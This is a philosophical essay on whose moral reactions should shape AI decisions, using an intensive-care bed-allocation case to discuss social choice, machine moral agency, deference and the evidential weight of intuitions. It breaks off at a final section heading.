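# Whose moral reactions should count when a machine decides

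## The question, the parties and the terms

Computer systems now make, or come close to making, decisions that people would call moral if a person made them. They may rank patients for scarce treatment, take down a disturbing photograph, or decide how much a driverless car may pollute other people's air in order to travel faster. People often disagree about what is right in such cases even after long thought, but somebody still has to settle how the system will decide. Two fields of research work on this problem. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe machine ethics as trying to give a system explicit moral reasoning, and value alignment as trying to get acceptable behaviour by having the system learn from human feedback. Designers in both fields have to ask whose moral reactions should shape the result, since the people who built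 the system, the people who use it, most of the people it affects, and strangers who read about it afterwards all have consciences.

### One bed and two patients

Suppose a hospital group uses a system to assign intensive-care beds when there are more patients than beds. One night, two patients need the last bed. The system's only rule is to give the bed to the patient expected to gain more years of life from it.

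| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 72 | 31 |
| Arrival | 9 p.m. | 11 p.m. |
| Chance of survival without the bed | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 60% | 40% |
| Further years of life, if they survive | 10 | 40 |
| Expected years gained from the bed | 5 | 12 |

The last row multiplies the improvement in the chance of survival by the years that would follow: 50 percentage points times 10 years for the older patient, and 30 points times 40 years for the younger. So the younger patient gets the bed, and the older one will probably die. A rule based only on the improvement in the chance of survival would have given the bed to the older patient, and so would a first-come, first-served rule. The younger patient also has an eight-month-old daughter, who is not counted in the calculation.

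The lead engineer at the company that built the system thinks the rule is right. A colleague who wrote the code is ashamed of having built something that marks people down for their age. The consultant on duty would have chosen the same patient. The nurse who has to tell the older patient's son feels guilty, though she can't say what she should have done instead. The son is outraged that a man who came in two hours later took his mother's place. His mother thinks the younger patient ought to have the bed. Readers in another country see the story in a newspaper, and some are appalled at the use of age. Others approve because they think a parent of a small child should come first, a reason that played no part in the decision.

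Real allocation problems have the same structure. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats aligning any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person as a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Its examples include real people's preferences about who should receive a kidney.

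### Developers, users, affected people and onlookers

A *developer* is a person or organisation that designs or trains the system and so determines how it decides. Here, the developers are the company and its engineers. A *user* puts the system to work for its own purposes, as the hospital group and its staff do. The patients don't use the software themselves, but they are *affected people*, meaning anyone whose interests or rights a decision affects. So are the son and the baby daughter. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of roles from the US standards agency, likewise includes among affected people anyone a system affects directly or indirectly, whether or not they interact with it. An *onlooker* has a moral reaction to a decision that does not otherwise affect them, as the newspaper readers abroad do.

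One person can hold several of these roles. If the consultant sat on the panel that helped the company write the rule, she was a developer then and is a user now. If the older patient were her mother, she would also be an affected person. The public is harder to classify. Anyone who lives near the hospital may need its last bed next winter, so local readers of the newspaper have a small stake, and only distant readers are purely onlookers. NIST lists the general public separately from affected people, yet describes it as the group most likely to feel the effects of AI directly, good and bad.

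The word *stakeholder*, meaning anyone with a recognised interest or role in a decision, hides this difficulty without solving it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) deliberately count all affected actors as stakeholders, often including the public at large, and acknowledge that other writers use the word more narrowly. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) ask a different question, which is who supplies a machine's motive to behave ethically, since on their account the machine does not supply it. They name designers, users and the regulators who keep order in society. The son is a stakeholder under Bachmann and colleagues' definition, but the 2017 list includes him only through whatever a regulator does for him.

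### Reactions, preferences, interests and judgements

The son wants his mother to have the bed, having it would be good for her, and he thinks the hospital was wrong to pass her over. His want is a *preference*, her good is an *interest*, and his belief that the hospital did wrong is a *moral reaction*. A moral reaction is a felt or considered response that an act is right, wrong, shameful or admirable, as distinct from how the act affects the person's own interests. Here all three favor giving the mother the bed, so they are easy to confuse. But the mother's own moral reaction conflicts with her interest, because she thinks someone else should get the bed.

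Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, makes a similar distinction. (He is not the Baum who wrote with Slavkovik.) A system that advances people's interests does what is good for them, but people do not always value what is good for them, and they also value other things. He also prefers the word "values", because "preferences" may be too narrow to cover everything people consider right or important. Some preferences have no moral content; for example, the consultant may want the system's alerts on her phone rather than on a pager. Baum and Slavkovik allow such preferences at the last stage of a decision, as long as they do not override the moral constraints.

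A moral reaction can be a sudden feeling, like the engineer's shame, or the product of thought. If she goes through the reasons for and against counting years of life and still thinks the rule is wrong, she has a *considered moral judgement*. Charisi and colleagues use "considered judgements" more loosely, for common-sense agreements about what is good or bad in particular cases, such as that murder is bad except in exceptional circumstances. But agreement is a poor sign of reflection, because a whole ward can share a reaction that nobody on it has examined.

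What a judgement is about also matters. Baum and Slavkovik separate evaluative judgements, about what matters morally in a situation and how good or bad the options are, from deontic judgements, about whether an act is permissible, forbidden or required. The nurse may think that the older patient's death is a terrible outcome and also that the hospital was permitted to let it happen. If researchers asked her only whether she felt bad about the decision, they would wrongly record her as an opponent of the rule.

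Her guilt involves *conscience*, a person's capacity to judge their own conduct morally and to be moved by that judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience*, conscience makes people aware of principles they hold deeply, lets them assess themselves against those principles and motivates them to act on them. Dent (1998), in *Conscience*, includes a sense in which conscience is a source of moral knowledge, but people still apply that knowledge to themselves. So the engineers and the hospital staff can have a bad conscience about the bed, because they built the rule or carried it out, while the son and the distant readers condemn what somebody else did. A proposal to consult "the conscience of the public" is usually a proposal to consult its moral reactions.

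A person's conscience can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty because, by the principles he grew up with, he has robbed Jim's owner. People treat their own conscience as a standard to live up to, but they treat someone else's as a fact about what that person believes. So a designer who asks the nurse about her guilt learns what she believes, and he may have political reasons, such as tolerance, to respect that belief, but he has not yet learned whether the rule is wrong. People can also hold moral beliefs without feeling guilt. The same entry cites work on psychopaths who feel no remorse though their moral beliefs are often normal, which is relevant to whether a machine without guilt could judge morally.

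### Whose welfare, and whose moral views

Writers on AI often confuse the question of whose welfare a decision should protect with the question of whose moral views should shape the rule behind it. The baby daughter shows why the two need separate answers. Her welfare is heavily at stake because she may lose her father, but she has no moral views. A reader abroad has moral views but nothing at stake. The hospital group could give the child's loss full weight under a rule that the doctors wrote alone. It could also poll the entire country and end up with a rule that leaves her out.

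A familiar principle of fairness is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. By that principle, having something at stake is enough for the son's view to count, but not for the daughter's, because any "say" she has will be an adult's guess at what she would think.

In an earlier paper, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum suggests that robots managing livestock might treat the animals better if they learned values from the animals as well as from the farmers. Cows can't be surveyed, however, and he concedes that designers would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer a cow's ethics. Where no direct method works, as with people not yet born, he suggests measurement by proxy, in which someone who is available describes the views the absent party would have. For a cow or an infant, this seems needlessly indirect. If the worry is that the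 animal suffers, a designer can count the suffering without first attributing a moral opinion to the animal. Baum observes that giving future generations a voice in a system's ethics is broadly similar to counting their welfare directly, and that a system might act the same way under either approach. Even so, the two approaches require different evidence, since the hospital can learn from a prognosis what the daughter stands to lose but not what anyone thinks is right.

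### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Suppose the hospital group decides that its system should follow society's view rather than its engineers' opinions. Baum argues that nobody can carry this out until someone has made three design decisions.

People have *standing* if their moral views count at all. A system that learned from the consultants' past choices would give standing only to the consultants. Baum gives the example of a driverless car that learns how to drive from its occupants. It may learn to go fast, while the people who breathe its exhaust have no influence on it. When a developer picks a rule, only the developer has standing. Even a seemingly harmless limit, such as counting only adults, excludes many people, since about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen. Baum thinks excluding children may matter little where their parents have standing, and he worries more about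 future generations, whom living people tend to discount.

*Measurement* is the decision about how to find out those people's views. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her answers about how she ought to drive would save fuel. Either method has some claim to capture her true view. The hospital group would face the same choice between the doctors' admission records and a questionnaire. It could also try to work out what the doctors would think after longer reflection, but it would then have to decide whether they should reflect alone or together.

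The choice of survey method can decide who lives, because two methods could lead to different patients getting the bed even if nobody changed their mind. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how far people mark down future gains and losses. The rates ran from minus 6% to infinity, and much of the spread appears to come from the researchers' procedures. In the case of the bed, the younger patient's years stretch over four decades and the older patient's over one. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the younger patient still leads, by 5.1 discounted years to 3.9, but at 10% the older patient leads, by 3.1 to 2.9.

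*Aggregation* is the choice of how to combine individual views into one. One vote per person would let the region's residents swamp the intensive-care staff, while equal weight for each party would give a dozen engineers as much say as the whole region. Some schemes come about by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, and a persistent minority taught it obscenities. Baum calls this principle "vote early and often". Similarly, a bed system that adjusted itself after every override would give the most say to the doctors who override most. Even majority voting can produce a cycle when there are three or more rules to choose from, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

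Conitzer (2023), a computer scientist, quotes much the same list of open problems, which he drew up with Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong in 2017: whose preferences should count, what the voting rule should be, and how to remove bias, prejudice and confusion from people's judgements.

Baum argues that designers cannot leave these decisions to society because society has no single aggregate ethical view. The same people, with the same opinions, yield different "views of society" depending on the choices made about standing, measurement and aggregation. The problem is therefore more than disagreement, since elections regularly produce results from disagreement. Asking society to make those choices raises the same problem again, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers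 cannot "let the AI figure it out" either, because they would first have to build in some way of figuring it out. Baum later called the attempt circular, because the aggregate cannot settle the choices that determine what the aggregate is.

He concludes that a designer who turns to society to avoid ethical decisions has failed to avoid them, and that one who does so out of fairness has a better case but has at most reduced how far their own views govern the system. Baum and Slavkovik agree, and add that the moral choices become harder to see once they are built into a trained model or a vaguely defined procedure.

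Bachmann and colleagues nevertheless want the weight of each stakeholder group to be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. They would also give stakeholders a say on whether anyone should build the system at all. This is still circular, since somebody has to choose the council. But a health ministry or an elected board could choose it instead of the firm that sold the software, and a later council could revise the weights that an earlier one set. The circularity argument establishes that someone must choose before any counting starts, but it doesn't follow that the choice belongs to the engineers.

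## Can a machine without a conscience judge morally?

The engineer who was ashamed of the bed rule might suggest a remedy. The system can't be ashamed of anything, so it should take account of people who can. Her suggestion rests on an argument:

1. Some of the system's decisions call for moral judgement.
2. The system has no conscience to supply that judgement.
3. Human moral reactions are the available source of it, or at least the available check on what the system does.
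4. So the system should weigh human moral reactions.

As worded, the conclusion gives the system a duty, but if premise 2 is right, the system can't recognise a duty or act on one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, notice the same oddity when they discuss what a driverless car should do, which sounds like asking what an avalanche should do. They suggest asking what the car's programmers should have designed it to do. In her Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can rightly be held responsible for them. She argues that existing AI systems are neither, because they have no mental states and so do not really act.

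The duty therefore falls on the people who build the system and, where they can adjust it, on the people who run it. Being strict about this matters because a laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) suggests that people get rid of guilt more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person. A manager who complains that "the system" ignored the family is describing a choice that somebody at the hospital or the company made.

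### What a rule leaves to judgement

On the night in question, the bed system did arithmetic and gave the bed to the patient with the larger number, which took no moral judgement. People at the company had made the moral judgement earlier, when they decided to count years of life. So premise 1 is true of the bed decision only in the sense that somebody had to judge at some point.

Rules alone would be enough for making moral decisions if morality were *codifiable*. Purves and colleagues count morality as codifiable if universal rules could capture the true moral theory and a person with no moral education could apply those rules competently in any situation. They think morality is not codifiable, and they cite philosophers of rival schools who agree that applying moral principles takes judgement.

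The bed rule gives some idea why. Suppose the older patient's chances have fallen because the hospital gave her the wrong drug. Many people would think the hospital now owes her something, but under the rule the error only lowers her expected years and so weakens her claim to the bed. A programmer could add an exception for hospital errors, but would then have to decide about errors by the ambulance crew. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) describes an algorithm that avoids making people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. It would wrongly avoid vaccinating children because the injections make them cry. Its programmer could make an exception for vaccinations, but the algorithm would still be avoiding crying rather than suffering, and it would fail again in some case that nobody had foreseen.

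So premise 1 holds for any system that people leave to handle unforeseen cases alone. It doesn't follow that the system itself must supply the judgement. If the consultant on duty can overrule the system, and has time to consider doing so, the system's lack of a conscience matters much less.

### Why feeling might be necessary

Premise 2 treats having no conscience as the same as having no moral judgement. But conscience concerns only one's own conduct, and the son condemned the hospital without relying on his conscience. A machine might likewise be able to judge a rule without feeling guilty about following it. Anyone defending premise 2 has to show that moral judgement itself depends on something machines lack.

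Purves and colleagues raise two objections to autonomous weapons that could fill the gap. The first is that morality can't be fully codified, so a machine that can only follow rules or act at random can't supply the judgement that rules leave out. The second would apply even if a weapon always chose the right target. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He kills only legitimate targets, but something still seems wrong with sending him. Sending a sociopathic soldier, whom moral reasons don't move at all, causes similar unease. They think the same objection applies to autonomous weapons, because acting for a reason requires some attitude towards that reason, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act, and they think a machine can't have such an attitude.

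They think this is a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but they concede that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. That concession matters a lot in a hospital, because if the bed system saved ten more patients a year than the doctors would have, those ten would probably accept its lack of motives.

Véliz argues that algorithms lack *sentience*, which she defines as the capacity, at a minimum, to experience pleasure and pain. Her *moral zombie* is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human moral agent but feels nothing, neither joy at saving a life nor guilt at ending one. She thinks the idea that such a creature could be a moral agent is incoherent, and that algorithms are partial, real-life versions of it.

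People considering an act imagine its effects on others, and they flinch or take pleasure at the thought because they know what pain and happiness feel like. That moves them to act well. A thing without feelings may hold a list of "values" with a number beside each, but it doesn't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons. When a robot offers to carry someone's heavy groceries, it is following an instruction, and the person's aching arms are not a reason *for the robot*. Sympathy doesn't require having had the same experience. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other pains.

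Part of Véliz's argument is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that people can only program it one way or another. This was a fair description of the systems she discusses, such as those that find vulnerable people and sell them places at poor for-profit colleges. But someone using a language model today can type in a reason and get a different answer. She could reply that the model doesn't treat the reason as a reason, since nothing matters to it. That may be so, but then her argument rests entirely on the claim about feeling, and the way the machines behave doesn't support it.

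### Semler's case for judgement without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in its states. Semler takes four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that a being could have each of them without being conscious in this sense.

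To act, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but that belief doesn't feel like anything. She can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. If people can act on these states without feeling them, a machine could too.

*Moral concepts.* People can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any. The concept of pain is a harder case, because how pain feels seems to be part of it. But people also think about other people's pain, which they don't feel. A being that could think about pain only in this way would still know that those in pain want it to stop, and that causing pain is bad.

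*Responsiveness to moral reasons.* Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. To act rightly, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against going that way, and take the longer path. Feelings help people do this, but fear and self-interest also interfere. People sometimes reason their way to the right act while feeling little.

For moral understanding, Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but different case. These are abilities to reason, and the list doesn't mention feeling.

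Semler and Véliz disagree most sharply over whether understanding morality requires feeling. Semler points out that people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they can't imagine what its suffering is like. And someone who has only been sad can be wrong to think she understands depression as a result. So moral understanding doesn't seem to come from extrapolating from one's own experience. This is a good reply to anyone who demands similar experience, but Véliz asks only for a basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain, which the people in both examples have. Semler admits that nobody has ever met a being that understood morality and felt nothing, and that her claim is speculative to that extent, but she says she has at least shifted the burden of proof.

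Véliz convincingly explains how feeling moves people to act well, but that isn't yet a reason to think that nothing else could move a different kind of agent. Véliz and Semler disagree much less about existing machines. In her thesis, Semler examines language models and systems that learn by trial and reward, and finds only minimal moral competence. That finding dates from January 2025 and may need revising as systems change, although better performance alone wouldn't answer her objection that they have no mental states. So premise 2 may be true of existing machines for a reason that has nothing to do with guilt.

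### A dilemma for the programmer

Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that programming a machine to make moral decisions reliably will be seriously difficult whether or not the machine is conscious. A machine that isn't conscious will plausibly lack capacities that people need to make moral decisions, such as empathy. That worry is weaker for a conscious machine, but such a machine may matter morally in its own right, and its makers will have created a being to do their bidding.

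If the second possibility were true, the hospital's bed system might dread nights when the ward is full. The company would have to ask whether it may put such a being to work at all and whether the being's distress should affect how it allocates beds, and data about the patients could not answer either question.

If Semler is right, a machine could judge well without having feelings that its makers could hurt. But she also expects the four capacities to be hard to build into a machine without consciousness, which people rely on heavily for them. She agrees with Jenkins and Purves on that practical point.

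### Copying human decisions

According to Premise 3, people can supply the missing judgement. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) imagines a machine that takes all its moral judgement from people. In the distant future, the designers of his Moral Decision Machine collect hundreds of years of human moral decisions. They store each one as a "snapshot" of the physical facts around it, including the context and the role of the person who decided. The machine gathers the same kinds of facts about a new situation, searches for a snapshot that is the same in all relevant respects, and does what the human did. In a hostage siege, it might match the number of entrances, the time of night and the hostage-taker's history, then copy an earlier negotiator until events diverge and it has to search again.

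Gudmunsen intends this as a counterexample to Purves and colleagues. The machine contains no moral principles, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can codify morality. It has no emotions either, but it responds as the original human did to the facts that gave that human a reason to act. He accepts that the machine might be erratic. If a cautious approach fails, the next match might be a negotiator who stormed the building. He doesn't think this makes it incompetent, since most negotiators respond to similar reasons and humans make mistakes too.

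No two situations are the same in every fact, so the designers have to decide which differences are "relevant" and which the machine may ignore. Gudmunsen says they should adjust the margin of error until most people agree that it takes account of every difference that matters morally. But deciding what matters morally is most of moral judgement. For example, the designers have to decide whether a patient whose decline is the hospital's fault should match one who got worse by herself. Searching the database can't settle this, because the answer determines how to search it. The machine therefore depends on its designers' sense of what is morally important, even if it needs no moral rules from them.

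The database also holds only what people did, and people, like Baum's fast-driving environmentalist, don't always do what they think is right. A snapshot of the nurse's night would leave out her guilt. To draw on moral reactions, the designers would have to record them too.

The company could also start from medical ethics codes, the law or a moral theory instead of moral reactions. People produced these too, but usually after more argument than goes into a reaction. Premise 3 is safer if it claims only that reactions are a useful check. The hospital could review any decision that shocks its staff, without assuming that the staff are right.

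### Does borrowed judgement count?

Even if the copying worked perfectly, Gudmunsen thinks the machine would not be a moral agent, because it practises *moral deference*: it adopts moral judgements because other people hold them, without understanding why they are right. In a well-known example from Hills, Eleanor enjoys meat but begins to wonder whether she should eat it. She asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts this without further thought. Many philosophers feel that she has made some kind of mistake, though they wouldn't mind if she took her friend's word on an ordinary matter of fact.

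They disagree about what the mistake is. Hills thinks that Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, and so may fail to see that eating chicken is wrong. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa point to how hard it is to identify somebody whose moral judgement is better than one's own. Andreas Mogensen thinks the problem is authenticity, because people's moral beliefs ought to express who they are, and borrowed beliefs don't.

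Gudmunsen thinks that only Mogensen's explanation, which he puts in terms of autonomy, disqualifies the machine. He argues that the machine is right to rely on people, as a blind person is right to rely on directions. He also says it has moral understanding because it responds adequately to moral reasons. This is hard to accept, because he concedes earlier that the machine might be unable to "express, identify or understand" those reasons, which is plainly a failure to understand on Hills's list of abilities. The machine would have Eleanor's trouble with chicken whenever a case differed from those in its database.

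Deference may undermine a machine's autonomy, because the machine's actions don't come from its own capacities or values. If so, the machine can't be responsible for what it does, and Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must be capable of responsibility. He suspects the same is true of systems that learn from human feedback, and perhaps of language models, which learn from human writing. This is awkward for the argument from a missing conscience because, if he is right, makers who respond to a machine's lack of judgement by having it copy other people's will end up with a machine that has no judgement of its own.

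The older patient needs a good decision about the bed, and a person who will answer for it if it turns out to be a bad one. She gains nothing from having a moral agent make the decision, because a deferring machine could make a good one, and its makers and the hospital would have to answer for it anyway.

Semler disagrees, and argues in her thesis that delegating a moral decision to a present-day system can be wrong even if the results are accurate and reliable. In her view, delegation replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour, which harms both the person affected and the moral life of whoever delegated the decision. She makes exceptions where little is at stake for the person affected, or where that person consents, as an employee might if she would rather have a machine decide whether to fire her. She also accepts that delegation might be better in a few "tragic choices",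 where every option leaves some moral taint. Deciding which of two dying patients gets the only bed looks very much like a tragic choice, but it is also a difficult decision with the highest stakes, which is the kind she wants people to keep. Her account therefore seems to give reasons both for and against delegating it.

The problem of deference can be avoided more simply, because the argument concludes only that the system should *weigh* human reactions. Critics of deference accept moral advice if the person who takes it also thinks for herself, and a system that considered the son's outrage together with the prognosis and the drug error would not be treating anyone's word as final. But either the makers must fix how much the outrage weighs, or the system must work it out using the moral judgement that, according to premise 2, it lacks.

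### The manager who feels no guilt

Imagine a hospital manager who feels neither guilt nor sympathy. She knows this, so before she sets a policy she asks nurses and families what they think of it, and she changes it if they are appalled. Her policies may well be better than those of a kinder manager who asks nobody.

The psychology of people like her is disputed. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that moral agency doesn't need empathy, because autistic people lack it and still deliberate and judge morally. Elisa Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Aaltola holds that autistic people have plenty of affective empathy, while psychopaths have little of it but are good at the cognitive kind. She concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral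 agents who behave badly, or that their problem may be poor rational self-control. Purves and colleagues assume that psychopaths can't appreciate moral reasons, but they admit that the data also fit the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts and aren't moved by them.

We can't learn much about machines from any of this. Psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so they have the basic acquaintance that Véliz asks for, and their failings can't show what a being with no feelings at all would lack. The manager is more useful for examining why someone keeps consulting other people. If she does it only when it suits her, she will stop when their answer would cost her a bonus. A machine consults people because its makers set it up to do so, and they too might end the consultation to save money.

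### Decisions to keep for people

Suppose engineers build a machine that is a genuine moral agent, as competent as any human, but not conscious. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) uses the name Indifference for the view that we would then have no reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker for any moral decision. She rejects this view because of two asymmetries, which her thesis sets out in full.

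The *moral status* asymmetry is that a human agent has interests and rights, so others can wrong her, while an unconscious machine has none. This assumes that moral status requires consciousness, which Semler notes some philosophers deny. The *affective* asymmetry is that the machine can know an act was wrong, regret it in the sense of wishing it had acted differently, and offer compensation, but unlike a human it can't feel guilty.

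Semler's examples are a mechanic and a military commander. A driver asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because her cat is sick. The driver needs a fair hearing and a working car, and a machine could provide both. The commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill the soldier. Semler thinks a human must make this decision, because a military unit depends on mutual trust and a sense of solidarity, and because a commander ought to feel the weight of the order and live with it afterwards. She would also keep machines off juries, because she thinks defendants should be judged by their equals in the moral community.

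The intensive care case falls somewhere between those of the garage and the army. The two patients have no relationship with whoever allocates the beds, but the son may want somebody to feel the weight of having refused his mother. The nurse felt guilty, but she hadn't made the decision, so it isn't enough to have a human with feelings somewhere in the process. If Semler is right about what the son is owed, the person who feels the weight should be the one who made the choice. A consultant doesn't make that choice by approving the system's output at three in the morning without reading it.

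### If the machine judged well

Suppose a later version of the bed system notices the drug error, explains why it matters, handles cases nobody foresaw, and gives reasons that usually persuade careful people. It now has moral judgement, though it still feels no guilt. Should its makers still have it weigh human reactions?

If the system could judge morally, people's reactions would no longer be needed to make up for a defect, so the original argument for counting them would not apply. The system's decisions would still need checking, because no instrument measures moral judgement. The hospital could find out whether the system had any only by comparing its decisions with thoughtful people's judgements of them, and it would have to keep doing so as new kinds of case arrived. A long good record would make the checking less urgent, as it does with a trusted colleague.

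Some reasons for giving certain decisions to a human don't depend on the machine's defects. A correct decision can still hurt a family by outraging them, and people may have a claim to some say in the rules they live under, however wise the rule-maker. Semler's asymmetries also still apply, since she assumed that the machine was competent. But these reasons don't help the makers decide how a machine should treat human reactions in the decisions left to it.

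Doctors are expected to talk to a patient's family even if they have excellent consciences. If a consultant refused because she trusted her own moral judgement, people would think worse of that judgement. So a machine's lack of a conscience can't be the whole reason it should consider how people feel about its decisions, because it should do so even if it had one.

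## Moral reactions as evidence, as harm and as claims

A moral reaction can matter as *evidence* of what is right, as a *harm* to the person who has it (or a benefit, if the reaction is relief or pride), and as a *claim* to be heard or, in some cases, to refuse. A consultant may talk to a patient's family for any of these reasons. The son might tell her something the hospital has missed, such as a wrong drug or an unfair rule. She may want to spare him pain. She may also think he is entitled to speak before the hospital gives the bed to somebody else, even if nothing he says is likely to change the outcome.

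These reasons often favour different people. The son is in great pain and has a good claim to a hearing, but his outrage is weak evidence against the rule, because he would probably have been outraged by any rule that passed his mother over. The newspaper readers abroad have nothing to gain, so self-interest doesn't distort their opinions. But the story upsets them only slightly at most, and few people would say that the hospital owes them a hearing. The older patient thinks the younger one should have the bed. Her opinion is unusually good evidence because it goes against her own interest, and she is also the only person in the case who can turn the bed down.

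The reasons also call for different responses. Suppose the hospital hid from the nurse how the system chose. She would feel no guilt, so the harm to her would be gone. But the hospital would lose whatever it could have learned about the rule from her guilt, and if she was entitled to know what she was helping to do, it would also have wronged her. A developer can't serve all these purposes by giving the system a single number for how upset people are.

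### Repugnance as a sign of wrongdoing

*The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) defends treating strong moral feelings as evidence. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, wrote it after scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, to argue for a US ban on human cloning. He grants that revulsion is not an argument, but he thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom people can't fully put into words. He says nobody can give a reason for condemning incest or cannibalism that is adequate to the horror they feel, and that this doesn't make the horror suspect. He therefore treats widespread revulsion as *prima facie* evidence of a violation, which stands until somebody rebuts it, and he puts the whole burden of argument on those who would call the revulsion timidity or superstition.

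Nussbaum (2004), in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, points out that condemning most of Kass's examples doesn't take any special wisdom. His list includes rape, murder, and sex between a father and daughter, which people can condemn because they harm someone who hasn't consented or can't. But many people have also felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at disabled people in public places. She argues that if Kass says this disgust was wise, he is endorsing something monstrous, and if he says it was mistaken, he needs a way of telling good disgust from bad, which he hasn't offered.

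Nussbaum also explains why disgust goes wrong, drawing on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. His subjects sniffed the same smell of decay from two vials. They usually liked it if they thought the vial held cheese, and found it repellent if they thought it held faeces. People also refuse to eat a cockroach they know is sterilised. So disgust depends heavily on what people believe about a thing's nature and origin, and it can persist after any danger is gone. Nussbaum thinks it is basically a fear of contamination, which people project onto groups they look down on.

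Disgust is the only moral feeling she criticizes. She defends indignation, which responds to a wrongful harm and rests on reasons that people can share. The son's outrage that a later arrival took his mother's place is indignation in this sense, and the hospital can examine his reason by asking whether arriving first should count. If a reader abroad says only that the case is sickening, the hospital has much less to examine.

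Kass also gives reasons against cloning, including that it would be an unethical experiment on the child, since the scientists transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. That argument works equally well for someone who feels no revulsion. This suggests a modest version of his view, in which repugnance is a reason to stop and look for what is wrong, and what we find settles the matter.

Even the modest version helps less with the bed than with cloning. A government can respond to horror at cloning by forbidding it, and nobody dies while the argument continues. The hospital can't hold off in the same way, because both patients will probably die if it leaves the bed empty. Whichever patient it chooses, somebody may be horrified. Using repugnance to assign the burden of proof doesn't help when every option is repugnant to somebody.

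### Debunking an intuition

Another criticism of moral feelings concerns where they come from. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, begins with a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told his subjects. A brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they suggest that the pair will be hurt, though the story rules this out. Many end by saying that they just know it's wrong. Their judgement survives when they withdraw their reasons, so those reasons can't have been its basis. Kass would see this as wisdom that people can't articulate, while Singer thinks they are rationalising a reflex.

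Singer's main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it right to throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But most think it wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one and save five. Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies the difference, and a popular suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of a large man lying on it will stop the trolley. Diverting the trolley then uses him as a means too, but most people still approve.

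Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people judging such cases and found that "personal" violations, like pushing the stranger, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones, like throwing the switch. Singer connects this with evolution. For most of human history people could only hurt each other at close range, so they developed an immediate emotional response to that kind of violence and none to throwing switches. He argues that whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago has no moral importance. If he is right, the difference between the two reactions isn't evidence of a moral difference between the cases.

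Part of the evidence has since weakened. Singer also reported that people who approved of personal violations took longer to decide, as if they had to overcome a feeling. McGuire and colleagues (2009), in *A Reanalysis of the Personal/Impersonal Distinction in Moral Psychology Research*, found that this result came from a few dilemmas in which almost everybody quickly rejected the violation.

Selim Berker made a more basic objection in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). The conclusion depends on the judgement that killing at close range is no worse than killing at a distance, which no brain scan can establish and which looks like another moral intuition. Greene's reply, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he calls a work in progress, credits Berker with forcing him to clarify his views. Singer had already accepted that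 Greene's data can't prove any moral view without further moral argument. So people who debunk moral reactions still have to make moral judgements, though debunking can show a person that two of their reactions differ for a reason they would be embarrassed to defend.

The same argument applies to the nurse and the lead engineer. The nurse stood next to the older patient and her son. The engineer chose the rule in an office, months earlier, for patients he would never meet, which is much more like throwing a switch. If physical closeness makes no moral difference, either she is overreacting or he is underreacting. Singer's theory explains why they feel differently, but not which reaction the hospital should correct. It does give some reason to worry about leaving the matter to developers, since their calm may come from their distance.

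### When many people agree

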